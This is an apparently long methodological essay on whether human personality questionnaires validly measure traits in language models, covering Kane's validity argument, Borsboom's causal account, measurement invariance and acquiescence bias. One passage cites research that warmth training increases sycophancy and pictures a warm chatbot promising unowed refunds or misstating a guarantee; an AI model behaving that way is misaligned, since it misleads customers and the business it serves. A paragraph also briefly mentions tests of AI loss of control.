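W doesn't appear in the formula because the company gives both models the same wordings. If a wording adds half a point to every model's score, A and B stay in the same order. W would matter if the company deployed any model that scored above 4, because a wording that raises scores could then lift a model above 4. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the formulas for both cases. The error in a ranking comes only from interactions with whatever is being ranked, while the error in an absolute score also includes effects such as W. If W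 had a variance of 0.20, the coefficient for absolute scores would be .17 with one wording and .84 with 27.

Asking the same question again doesn't solve the problem. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a language model graded twenty responses twice and gave identical grades both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would have been however bad the grader was. Repeating a fixed prompt measures only the randomness in how the model picks its words, so the company could run one wording a thousand times and still have the whole 0.30 in its error.

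Counting prompts can be misleading too. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols, and combined them in every possible way. This gave 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for each persona and item, but only five different instructions. If a model's answers vary with the wording of the instruction, averaging over all 625 prompts divides that variance by five, not 625.

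Schwager and colleagues tested 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the Big Five Inventory and a Dark Triad questionnaire. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare the probabilities that a model gave to the five answers under different prompts. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so moving all of it from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as 1. On the Big Five Inventory, the answer probabilities under two prompts with the same meaning differed by 0.50 to 1.05 on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols shifted the probabilities more than paraphrasing the item did.

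They also compared the effect of this rewording with that of switching between five personas. For a substantial share of the items, the four kinds of rewording together explained more of the variation than the personas did. The personas explained more in larger models than in smaller ones, but even at 14 billion parameters, rewording explained more than the personas did on some items.

These results probably overstate the problem for the best current models, which are far larger. The persona descriptions may also have contained little information about Big Five traits, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge, which would make any rewording look important by comparison. The company also can't take its 0.10 and 0.30 from this study, which compared personas within one model rather than different models. But the company has only two candidates, so it can try thirty varied wordings and count how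 often A outscores B.

The thirty wordings should be a fair sample of the acceptable ones. Nobody has a list of all acceptable prompts from which to draw at random, so the statistics depend on the researchers' judgement that the prompts they thought of resemble the ones they didn't. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three families of prompts as a sample from a broader universe of common prompting strategies.

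### From the questionnaire to the complaints desk

Even with 27 wordings, the company has shown only that A reliably describes itself as more agreeable than B. To conclude that A will treat customers better, it needs evidence that models with higher scores do so. Existing studies comparing questionnaire scores with models' behaviour mostly found weak relations, and some found the opposite of what the trait predicts.

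Suppose, generously, that the models' average scores over all wordings correlate .30 with how agreeably they treat customers. Scores from 27 wordings would then correlate .30 × √.90 = .28 with that behaviour, and by the same calculation as before, the higher-scoring model would treat customers more agreeably about 59 per cent of the time. With a single wording, the correlation would be .15 and the figure 55 per cent. The 26 extra wordings improve the company's chances of choosing the more agreeable model by about four percentage points, and no number of wordings could raise them above 60 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is in the extrapolation from scores to behaviour, which more questionnaire data can't reduce.

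The company could shorten this step by testing both models on a few hundred past complaints and asking experienced staff to rate the replies. The test would then consist of the kind of task the company cares about. The company would still have to extrapolate, because real customers write back and may lose their temper, but far less than when it goes from the item "has a forgiving nature" to an argument about a late parcel.

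Kane has pointed out that standardising a test makes generalization easier, because the questions are alike, but makes extrapolation harder for the same reason. Complaints differ from one another much more than questionnaire items do, so the company would need many complaints and several raters to get a stable average. The extra work would usually be worthwhile, since the company can fix a shortage of complaints by collecting more.

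Even if A really is kinder to customers, the company still has to show that this is a good reason to deploy it. Shao and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, whose title states that training language models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". A warm chatbot might promise refunds that the company doesn't owe, or comfort a customer with wrong information about a guarantee.

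According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a decision rule based on scores should reflect what the decision-maker values, be fair to different groups and have no harmful effects on the wider system. If A were kinder on average but impatient with customers who write poor English, it could fail the fairness condition. Kane thus also considers consequences, but at the decision step, whereas Messick made them an aspect of validity as a whole.

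### Observable attributes and theoretical constructs

The company can use the word "agreeably" in its argument without a theory of agreeableness. It could define agreeable treatment as the average rating its staff would give a model's replies to all the complaints that reach the desk. Kane calls this kind of attribute observable. Its value is an average over a target domain, which is a specified range of possible observations. Nobody can observe the whole domain, but the company can sample it, and it doesn't have to know why A's replies are kinder.

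The target domain is larger than any test, so a test score can misrepresent it. If the company's sample contained only complaints about late parcels, its average could be far from the average for all complaints. Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test rules out this kind of error, because it leaves nothing beyond the test for a score to misrepresent.

A theoretical construct is an attribute that gets its meaning from a theory. Suppose an engineer at the company reasons that A is agreeable, that agreeable agents care about people's welfare, and that A will therefore respond well to a customer who mentions thoughts of suicide. The sample contained no such message, so the engineer is relying on a claim about what underlies A's kind replies and on a law that connects it to a new situation. Kane's procedure then requires evidence for the theory as well as for the score,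 and Cronbach and Meehl's network becomes an additional part of the chain of inferences.

When a paper describes a model as agreeable, readers often can't tell whether it means the model's average behavior over ordinary requests or a trait that explains that average. The average needs no theory, but it supports no conclusions about unusual requests. A trait would support such conclusions, but there is not yet an established theory of chatbots to back them. A company concerned about a rare and dangerous situation would do better to add examples of it to the test.

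### Recognising a model by its answers

Some interpretations of a questionnaire make no claim about traits or behaviour. Shao and colleagues, for example, asked whether a model's answers form a reproducible profile that identifies the model. Their questionnaires had 157 items covering the Big Five, moral foundations, thinking styles, attitudes to social hierarchy and sadistic impulses. Each of the nine models answered every item five times in Chinese and five times in English, with each item in a separate request. The prompt told the model to answer as itself and not to play a human.

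The researchers then trained standard classification programs to identify the model from its answers. They used four of the five runs for training and the fifth for testing, and repeated this until each run had been the test once. Random guessing among the nine models would be right 11 per cent of the time.

| What the program saw | Share of profiles it assigned to the right model |
|---|---|
| Answers | 81–83% |
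| Only which items had no answer | 67–78% |
| Both | up to about 84% |
| Trained on English, tested on Chinese | up to 78% |
| Trained on Chinese, tested on English | up to 73% |

This is good evidence for the modest interpretation. The models differed consistently across runs, and enough of the differences remained when the language changed to make most profiles recognisable. Random answering or a style common to all chatbots could not have produced these results.

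The evidence for generalization is narrow. The researchers wrote a second prompt, but its English version differs only slightly from the first, with changes such as "indicate how accurately" in place of "decide how accurately". They used it to measure how far scores shifted, not to test whether the programs could still identify the models. They also collected the answers to the second prompt in late June 2026, more than two months after the first set, so updates to the models could have caused some of the shifts. The programs always chose among nine models they had already seen, which is easier than detecting that a profile belongs to none of them.

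A customer might still find such profiles useful, for instance to check whether a provider has quietly replaced the model behind its service. The customer would need to know how often the check raises a false alarm and how often it misses a replacement, but not whether the model has a personality.

The trait interpretation needs much more support. A program can recognise a model by its odd answers to a handful of items, even if those answers have nothing to do with a common trait. The programs recognised most profiles from the pattern of unanswered items alone, which shows how little recognition depends on a trait. Shao and colleagues themselves describe the profiles only as response tendencies, call the construct validity of human questionnaires for models provisional, and say that research has yet to establish when the profiles predict behaviour.

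### Benchmarks as tests

Machine learning researchers have a similar problem with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they compare models. They may claim that a model can reason in general because it scored well on a set of exam questions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) adapts Kane's validity argument into a checklist of sixteen questions for tests of language understanding. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) connects each claim about a model to the kinds of evidence it requires. One of its questions is whether strong results in mathematics indicate broad reasoning ability or only skill at mathematics tests.

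*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to tests of whether AI systems could escape human control, but leaves out two of the framework's kinds of validity. It omits the consequences of using the tests because it examines only the claims. Kane could accept that, since the argument doesn't end in a decision that needs defending. It also omits comparison with a criterion, because no accepted standard exists. This omission is understandable but more serious, because the argument must still extrapolate from the test to the world, and that extrapolation is harder to check without a criterion. Tests of chatbots' agreeableness have the same problem.

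Freiesleben and Zezulka turn Kane's approach into four steps. The researcher defines the intended inference, states the conditions under which it would be valid, collects evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Researchers may have to repeat the steps several times.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Computer scientists long treated lower error rates on ImageNet as progress in recognising images generally. When a group of researchers collected new photographs by the original procedure, the programs did 11 to 14 per cent worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. Tests on other sets of images gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore claim only that programs which rank higher on ImageNet tend to rank higher elsewhere, and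 no longer that a program's error rate on ImageNet is its error rate on images in general.

A personality researcher could make the same retreat, from "this model's agreeableness is 4.4" to "this model is more agreeable than that one", but this protects only against effects that all models share. It worked for ImageNet because the new photographs lowered every program's score by a similar amount, like a wording with a large W and small interactions. With questionnaires, the interactions seem considerable. In Schwager and colleagues' study, Qwen models reacted most to changes in the instruction and Llama models to changes in the answer symbols. In Shao and colleagues' study, switching languages shifted some models' profiles much more than others.

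Freiesleben and Zezulka also examine a negative conclusion. In 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to a contest to predict the life outcomes of American teenagers from data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best model scored .23 for material hardship and .19 for school grades. Concluding from these scores that life outcomes are unpredictable also requires an argument, which has to rule out that the sample was too small or that the survey missed the important facts.

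The same caution applies to inferring from the weak correlations with behaviour that language models have no traits. The correlations are enough to reject the company's extrapolation, though, because it requires positive evidence that the scores predict how a model treats customers.

### Can a claim be too cautious to fail?

Kane counts an interpretation as valid if the tester has stated it clearly and supported it with appropriate evidence. One objection is that this standard is too easy to meet. A tester could claim only that A chose more agreeable answers than B to these sixty items this afternoon, which is almost certainly true unless the software misread the replies.

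Kane accepts that modest claims need less evidence than ambitious ones. But he holds that validity belongs to the claim and not to the test, so validating a modest claim doesn't validate an ambitious one based on the same test. If the company picks its chatbot on the basis of this afternoon's answers, its argument includes an extrapolation and a decision, even if nobody wrote them down. Kane wants evaluators to judge whether an argument is complete and coherent as well as whether each inference is plausible, and an argument that leaves out steps people rely on is incomplete. A vague claim such as "A shows agreeable tendencies" doesn't help either, because it is unclear what would count against it, and Kane doesn't regard ill-defined interpretations as valid.

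This is a good answer as long as somebody compares the stated claim with how people use it. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that a validity argument can support one interpretation of a result without showing whether people have since replaced that interpretation with a broader one. A journalist could easily turn Shao and colleagues' reproducible profiles into an article about which chatbot has the nicest personality. Their argument would be as sound as before, but it wouldn't support the article.

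A more fundamental objection is that Kane never says what it takes for a test to measure something. In *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, Borsboom and Markus (2013) use the case of phlogiston against him too, because the chemists' well-supported measurements would seem to have been valid by his standard. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* (2012) adds that many theorists who define validity in terms of interpretations struggle to do so consistently and slip back into asking whether the test measures what it should.

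Kane, like Messick, treats validity as a matter of degree and holds that it can change as the evidence changes, as it did for phlogiston. He also requires the interpretation to specify what is measured, either as an average over a target domain or as a construct in a theory, and the tester needs evidence that supports whichever interpretation they choose. An average is enough for a company that only wants considerate replies to complaints.

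Kane's approach isn't enough to establish whether a language model has a trait at all. The best available argument for the trait could satisfy all of Kane's requirements even if the trait didn't exist, as happened with the chemists' argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard Kane's approach and causal accounts like Borsboom's as complementary. In their view, Kane's approach concerns when researchers are justified in drawing a conclusion from a score, while a causal account concerns what has to exist for the score to be a measurement.

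## The causal account: the attribute must exist and produce the answers

Kane's procedure does not specify what must be true of the world for a score to be a measurement. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom and colleagues define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and "variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes".

The agreeableness scale of the BFI-2 is valid for language models only if agreeableness exists in models and differences in it cause them to answer items such as "has a forgiving nature" differently. If models have this attribute but their answers depend entirely on a habit of giving approved answers, the scale measures that habit instead of agreeableness.

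This definition has consequences that most writers on validity reject. Yet Borsboom admits in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), that it may look almost trivial, and he expects many readers to reply that they already teach it to their students.

### Validity as a fact about a test

Messick and Kane treat validity as a judgement about evidence, which makes it a matter of epistemology (how we know things). Borsboom and his co-authors treat it as a matter of ontology (what exists). On their view, a test is valid or not whatever anyone believes about it, just as a bridge is or isn't strong enough to carry a lorry before an engineer inspects it. Validation corresponds to the inspection, so researchers can validate a test carefully and still be wrong, and a test can be valid before anyone has evidence that it is.

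Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth*, compare validity and validation to truth and verification. They propose that an IQ test is valid for intelligence if and only if the sentence "IQ-scores measure intelligence" is true. Whether it is true depends on what "measure" means, and they consider three theories:

- Measuring might mean assigning numbers that preserve the relations we observe between people. The sentence is then false, because two people with different patterns of answers can get the same IQ.
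- Intelligence might simply be the score that a person would average over endless repetitions of the test. The sentence is then true, but so is the matching sentence for every other test, since any test measures its own average.
- Measuring might mean that expected scores rise with a latent variable and depend on nothing else. The sentence could then be true or false, and researchers would have to find out.

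They concluded that the meaning of validity depends partly on the theory one chooses. Borsboom later withdrew that conclusion and defended the causal definition.

He also rejects the view that only interpretations can be valid. He invents a test with one question, "write down a number between 70 and 130", and interprets the answers as measuring no psychological attribute. In his example, the answers don't correlate with height, IQ or extraversion, so the evidence supports the interpretation even though the test measures nothing. Kane could accept all of this, since the interpretation is that the test is useless. But the example does show that an interpretation can be well justified when the test isn't valid for anything of interest, so we need a way to talk about both the interpretation's justification and the test's validity.

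### Causes instead of correlations

Borsboom argues that even a perfect correlation can't make a test valid. Measuring the loudness of thunder does not measure the brightness of lightning, however closely the two correlate. A valid test can also fail to produce a correlation. If all the rods in a set are the same length, a metre stick's readings can't correlate with length, because neither varies. The stick still measures each rod's length, because it would give different readings if the lengths were different.

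The example of the rods also applies to language models. If fifty models all score 4.4 on agreeableness, the scale may be working properly on models that happen to be equally agreeable, or it may be unable to detect differences. A researcher couldn't tell which from these scores alone, and would need to find or train a model that really was less agreeable and see whether it scored lower.

On this account, a test is either valid or not, because the attribute either affects the scores or doesn't. How precisely the test measures and what else affects the scores are separate questions, so even a very unreliable test can be valid. The usual rule that reliability limits validity applies only to how well a score can predict something.

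Borsboom illustrates the causal account with grass. The height of grass is a valid test of the seed's genetic quality, because better seed grows taller grass. If a gardener has mown half the lawn, height also depends on where the mower has been, so it is a valid test of both seed quality and mowing. Likewise, an IQ test is valid for intelligence, but also for dyslexia and motivation if these affect the scores.

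The causal condition is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, and much easier than the existence condition. Suppose real agreeableness accounted for 2 per cent of the variance in models' scores, and a habit of giving approved answers accounted for the other 98 per cent. The scale would be valid for agreeableness on the causal account, but almost useless for finding an agreeable model.

The definition also does not imply that a test that is valid for people is valid for models. Borsboom regards validity as a property of the test, but he allows that an attribute may affect the scores in some populations and not in others.

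### Why latent variable models presuppose a real attribute

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a researcher can't use the equation Xᵢ = aᵢ + λᵢξ + eᵢ without deciding whether the latent variable ξ exists.

Latent variable models are useful because different items can measure the same thing. Computerised tests that give each person different questions depend on this. It would be impossible if ξ were only a summary of the answers, such as a weighted sum, because different items would give different sums and so different latent variables. In a test with items a, b and c, the sum of a and b would be one latent variable and the sum of b and c another, so the test couldn't measure just one thing.

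In the usual model, which psychometricians call reflective, the answers depend on the latent variable. Dominance, for example, leads people to agree that they would make good military leaders. Sociologists often use the reverse, a formative model, for socioeconomic status. They calculate status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise raises a person's status. Status can therefore be just a summary of its indicators, but a researcher who models dominance as a cause of the answers assumes that it exists independently of them.

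The models also allow for mistakes. A test may put John above Jane in intelligence when Jane is more intelligent, and the theory can give the probability of such an error. For this error to be possible, there must be a fact about which of them is more intelligent apart from their scores, because if intelligence were nothing but the score, John would be more intelligent by definition.

Borsboom and colleagues reject the view that a model only has to fit the answers and needn't be true. They give two models that fit any data equally well, one with a single latent variable and the other with two correlated ones. If "true" means only "fits the answers", assuming that one model is true is the same as assuming that the other is. A researcher could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one. They concede that someone who regards latent variables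 as human inventions might be able to make sense of this, but they leave that person to explain how.

This argument shows what researchers assume when they use reflective models, but it doesn't show that the assumption is correct. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins, the researcher scored the tosses as if they were test answers, and the scores fitted a standard latent variable model perfectly. They also point out that the correlations used to support five personality dimensions would support six types of person equally well. So a researcher who fits a reflective model to language models' answers assumes that a real attribute exists, and a good fit is little evidence that it does.

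### What differences between people can't show about one person

Borsboom and colleagues argue that the usual studies, which test many people once, can support a causal claim about a population, such as "differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores", but not one about a single person, such as "Einstein's intelligence caused his IQ score".

The claim that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent is about one person. If we imagine John in his place, we are comparing two people instead. To imagine a less intelligent Einstein, we would have to know what would be different inside him, and data on how people differ from one another don't contain that information.

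Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. His perception, working memory and long-term memory all contribute, but intelligence isn't a further step in the process. The process may also vary between people. John and Peter, who are equally intelligent, may fail the same item for different reasons, John because he can't remember the patterns and Peter because he can't imagine rotating them.

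A difference in height has the same effect within one person as between two people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Psychologists can't assume the same is true of traits. In simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, each person's answers varied over time according to that person's own set of latent variables. Some people had one latent variable and others had two or more. When the researchers analysed everyone's answers from a single occasion, a model with only one or two latent variables fitted excellently, even when most of the individuals had a different structure.

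Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three possibilities for a construct:

- It is locally homogeneous if each person varies over time along the same dimension that separates people from one another. Mood may be like this.
- It is locally heterogeneous if the structure within individuals differs from person to person.
- It is locally irrelevant if it hardly varies within anyone and only distinguishes people from one another, as a perfectly stable trait would.

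They find it slightly embarrassing that psychologists can't say which of these describes personality traits.

### Fifty models and one model

Suppose a researcher gives the BFI-2 to fifty language models without assigning them characters, and one latent variable accounts for their answers on the agreeableness scale. If the models are varied enough, this is some evidence that the differences between them have a common source. The source could be agreeableness, but it could also be the amount of training on human preferences, or a habit of giving approved answers.

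The result wouldn't show that any single model contains a quantity that determines its answers to all twelve items. Two models could get the same score in different ways, as John and Peter did. One might call itself forgiving because its developer trained it on a written description of a forgiving character, and the other because human raters rewarded its gentle replies.

The result also wouldn't show what happens when someone changes a model. Suppose courtesy and honesty rise together across the fifty models because careful developers train for both. Telling one of these models to be more courteous could still make it less honest, if it started to hide unwelcome facts. A company that added this instruction expecting honesty to rise too, as it did across the sample, would be making the mistake that Borsboom and his colleagues warn about.

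To find out how likely a person is to give a certain answer, a tester would have to ask the same question many times and wipe the person's memory after each answer. For people this is only a thought experiment, and Borsboom and colleagues conclude that nobody can test whether a measurement model holds for each individual in this sense. But a tester can repeat a question to a language model without any memory of earlier answers by opening a fresh context each time.

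To see which of a model's answers change together, the researcher has to vary something, such as the instructions or the assigned character. The result may depend on what was varied. For example, courtesy and trust might rise and fall together when the character changes but not when the language does. The model would then have no single structure to compare with the differences between models.

### A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm

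Sühr and colleagues adopt the 2004 definition for tests of AI systems. They compare giving a personality questionnaire to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without first showing that the test measures that trait in models.

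A personality test might fail to measure a language model's traits for two reasons. First, its developers calibrated it on people, and items may relate to traits differently in models. Second, the traits may be the wrong ones. The Big Five summarise the thoughts, feelings and behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives. Anxiety or trust may be meaningless for a language model, and some other attributes may make sense only for models.

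The robot comparison is more decisive than the evidence about models. Engineers know how a robot arm works and that it has no heart, but nobody knows as much about agreeableness in a language model. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that we can't prove models lack personality. By the definition they adopt, an unvalidated test may still be valid, so the error they describe is drawing a conclusion without enough evidence. Calling this error "ontological" suggests they have shown that the attribute is absent.

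The weak factor loadings found for GPT-4 also leave open whether the model has the attribute. On Borsboom's view, a test can work differently in two groups and still measure the attribute in both. Different loadings are, however, a good reason not to compare a model's score with a person's.

Sühr and colleagues use working memory to show how scientists can establish that an attribute exists. In 1974, psychologists began to propose that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory. The idea was mainly theoretical at first, and it was unclear whether working memory existed, was part of short-term memory, or was the same thing under another name. Over the following decades, experiments increasingly indicated that the two were connected but distinct, though no single paper settled the matter. One of the later studies, from 1999, used latent variable models, which are fitted to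 correlations, so the causal account still allows correlations as evidence. But the work took about 25 years, and human memory stayed much the same over that time. Researchers can't assume such continuity between language models released even a few years apart.

Direct intervention could speed up work on the causal condition. Borsboom says the strongest possible evidence for a test would be the ability to change someone's position on the attribute by just enough to produce a chosen change in the expected answers. Nobody can do this with a person's attitudes, but Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can alter a model's parameters, training data or context and see whether its answers change as the theory predicts. It is hard, however, to know whether the intervention changed the attribute. Telling a model that it is extremely agreeable will raise its score, but this may show only that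 the instruction affects the answers. Researchers could have better evidence if they first identified an internal state from how considerately the model treats users, without using the questionnaire. If strengthening that state raised the agreeableness score but left scores on unrelated traits unchanged, that would be good evidence that the state affects the answers. Whether to call the state "agreeableness" would still depend on its other effects.

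### Can anyone meet the standard?

Critics often complain that the definition sets a standard without giving a method, since researchers can't tell from scores alone whether agreeableness exists. Borsboom and his colleagues accept this, because a definition of truth doesn't tell us how to discover truths either. They recommend studying the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than its relations to other attributes. This is sound advice for a mercury thermometer, where we can explain how heat moves the column. Nobody can yet give a comparable explanation of how agreeableness leads a person, let alone a language model, to claim to be forgiving.

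The same gap leads to the objection that the account would disqualify most personality tests for people. Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge that researchers generally have no idea what happens between reading a personality item and answering it. But not knowing the process doesn't make a test invalid. The definition requires only that differences in the trait cause differences in scores, which may be true of many personality tests. Some psychologists have argued that it must be true, because it is hard to see how fictional traits could predict real outcomes. But prediction is only weak evidence for a particular cause, because one thing can predict another without causing it, as thunder predicts lightning.

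Borsboom says that a researcher who calculates socioeconomic status is constructing an index, not measuring anything, so the question of validity doesn't arise. If human traits turned out to be summaries of many separate habits, personality scores would be indexes too. Many psychologists would find this hard to accept, but it wouldn't stop them from using the scores. Critics also can't reject a language model's score merely because nobody knows the mechanism behind it, since the same is true of people's scores. A better argument is that people's scores predict at least some of their behaviour, while models' scores have mostly failed to predict theirs.

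Kane resists making validity depend on causal theories, which most fields don't have, and he has written that talk of truth seems hollow in many testing situations. Freiesleben argues against realism about the attributes of language models in particular. Part of Kane's objection fails, because the definition doesn't require the tester to have a theory. Borsboom insists that psychologists should be able to suspect that IQ tests measure intelligence before they know any laws about it. But Kane is right that testers often have to act before they can establish a cause. A company that has to choose a chatbot this month can't wait for the kind of research that established working memory.

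Such a company may not need a cause at all, because a score can guide a decision without measuring anything. Borsboom agrees, and sees no reason why a test meant for prediction should first be shown to measure an attribute. He adds that tests which measure well are often poor at prediction. Suppose that two questions each correlate .30 with how kindly models treat customers, and that the two questions correlate c with each other. The best weighted combination of the answers then has a correlation R with kindness, where

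R² = 2 × .30² / (1 + c)

If the questions are uncorrelated, c is 0 and R is .42. If they correlate .80, as two good measures of one attribute might, R is only .32, because the second question mostly repeats the first. Someone who wants to predict kindness should therefore look for weakly correlated questions, rather than the strongly correlated ones suited to measuring a single attribute.

The company would still be relying on a correlation it can't explain, so it would have to recheck the prediction for each new model.

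## What drives the answers: trait, response bias or neither

A trait score assumes that the trait drives the answers. If the BFI-2 works for a group of respondents, the more agreeable ones agree more with "has a forgiving nature" and less with "starts arguments with others". Researchers can check for this pattern using the answers alone, and since 2023 they have done so on increasingly large samples of models. The results mostly count against the questionnaires, but some papers draw stronger conclusions about the models than the results support.

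### Equal traits, equal answers

Before comparing a model's score with a person's, a researcher needs to know that the questionnaire works the same way for both. This property is measurement invariance, which Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, defined with one equation:

F(x | ξ, g) = F(x | ξ)

F is the distribution of answers x, ξ is the respondent's trait level and g is the respondent's group. The equation has to hold for every combination of x, ξ and g. Wu, Li and Zumbo explain that once you know someone's true level, knowing their group doesn't change the probability of any score. Two equally open-minded respondents should be equally likely to pick "agree a little", whether they are Danish, Japanese or language models. The groups can still differ in how open-minded they are on average.

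Researchers can't observe ξ, so they usually fit the equation Xᵢ = aᵢ + λᵢξ + eᵢ in each group and compare the results. If the loadings λᵢ are equal, a given difference in the trait changes the answers by the same amount in both groups. To compare the groups' averages, researchers also need equal constants aᵢ, because otherwise one group could agree more with a statement at the same level of the trait. The strictest version of the comparison also requires equal variance in eᵢ.

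Sühr and colleagues found that the item about being inventive had a loading of .60 in people (36 per cent of the variance) and .25 in runs of GPT-4 (about 6 per cent). The drop suggests that the item violates invariance, but a narrower spread of open-mindedness among the runs could also produce it, because standardised loadings depend on how much respondents differ. Suppose the item worked identically in both groups, but the variance in open-mindedness among runs of GPT-4 was 12 per cent of that among people. The trait would then contribute .36 × .12 = .043 to the variance of the answers, and everything else would contribute .64. The trait's share would be .043/.683, or about 6 per cent, and the loading would be .25. A narrower spread wouldn't explain why the item's loading on conscientiousness also changed, from .04 to −.21. But that change could be chance, since with only 100 runs a correlation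 that is really zero will fall outside ±.20 about one time in twenty.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), has broader evidence. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave each model 50 Big Five items, reversed the answers to the reverse-keyed items, and subtracted the average of these reversed answers from the average for the forward-keyed items. The difference should be close to zero for a respondent who attends to content, and it averaged about zero among 1,015,342 people. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's difference was high but not extreme, since 11 per cent of people had a higher one.

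They also had each language model answer the BFI-2 as 100 assigned characters. In people, the sixty items form five fairly distinct groups, one for each trait, but none of the language models reproduced this pattern. The researchers measured fit with the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect and .95 is the usual minimum. A statistical model with five traits scored between .24 and .58, depending on the language model and on whether earlier answers stayed in the context. Human answers to another Big Five questionnaire reached only .71, so failing the usual standard doesn't by itself set language models apart from people. But human data met or nearly met the standard once the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones and allowed for acquiescence. The same calculation never reached a solution for the language models' data.

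Coefficient α did not reveal these problems. Llama 2's α averaged .94 when earlier answers stayed in the context, higher than the human .87, although a single trait fitted its answers badly (.49). Because no model's answers fitted the five-trait structure, the researchers couldn't formally compare loadings between groups.

### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

A poor fit shows that something is wrong with the usual equation, but not what. Meyer and colleagues proposed a more specific one, with a separate term for response bias:

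xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale, and θᵢ is the respondent's trait level on the same scale. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias bᵢ shifts all of a respondent's answers by the same amount, regardless of item content, and eᵢⱼ is noise.

If a respondent answers enough items, the noise averages out. The average answer is then θ + b on the forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones. Call these averages X₊ and X₋. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

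θ = m + (X₊ − X₋)/2

b = (X₊ + X₋)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.8 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. Its trait level is barely above the midpoint, but it adds a full point to every answer. A tester who used only the forward-keyed items would report a neuroticism score of 4.2, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would give the same model a score of 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

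The gap between their scores is 2b, the same quantity that Sühr's group calculated in 2023. In these terms, the bias was 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

With many respondents, the same reasoning shows whether they differ mainly in trait or in bias. A higher trait level raises X₊ and lowers X₋, while a higher bias raises both. If trait and bias are independent across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is σ²(b) − σ²(θ), and each average has a variance of σ²(b) + σ²(θ). Dividing gives their correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

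σ²(b) / (σ²(θ) + σ²(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and a correlation of +1 that they differ only in bias.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people. The table gives the correlation between respondents' averages on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The last column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to every item.

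| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | .73 | .63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | .64 | .57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | .81 | .74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | .61 | .55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | .68 | .59 |

People who agree that they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool, whereas models that agree with one statement tend to agree with the other. For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + .68)/2 = 84 per cent of the variance between models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9 per cent of the variance between people. Across the five traits, the share is 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people. Without the five constant responders, the share in models would still be about 78 to 87 per cent.

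These percentages describe the raw answers, not the scores. If a fraction p of a scale's items is reverse-keyed, a respondent's score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, because the bias b enters with opposite signs on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The next table shows how much of the variance in models' neuroticism scores would come from bias on scales with different keying, using the ratio of 84 to 16 and ignoring noise.

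| Share of items reverse-keyed | Share of score variance from bias |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 45% | 5% |
| 50% | 0% |

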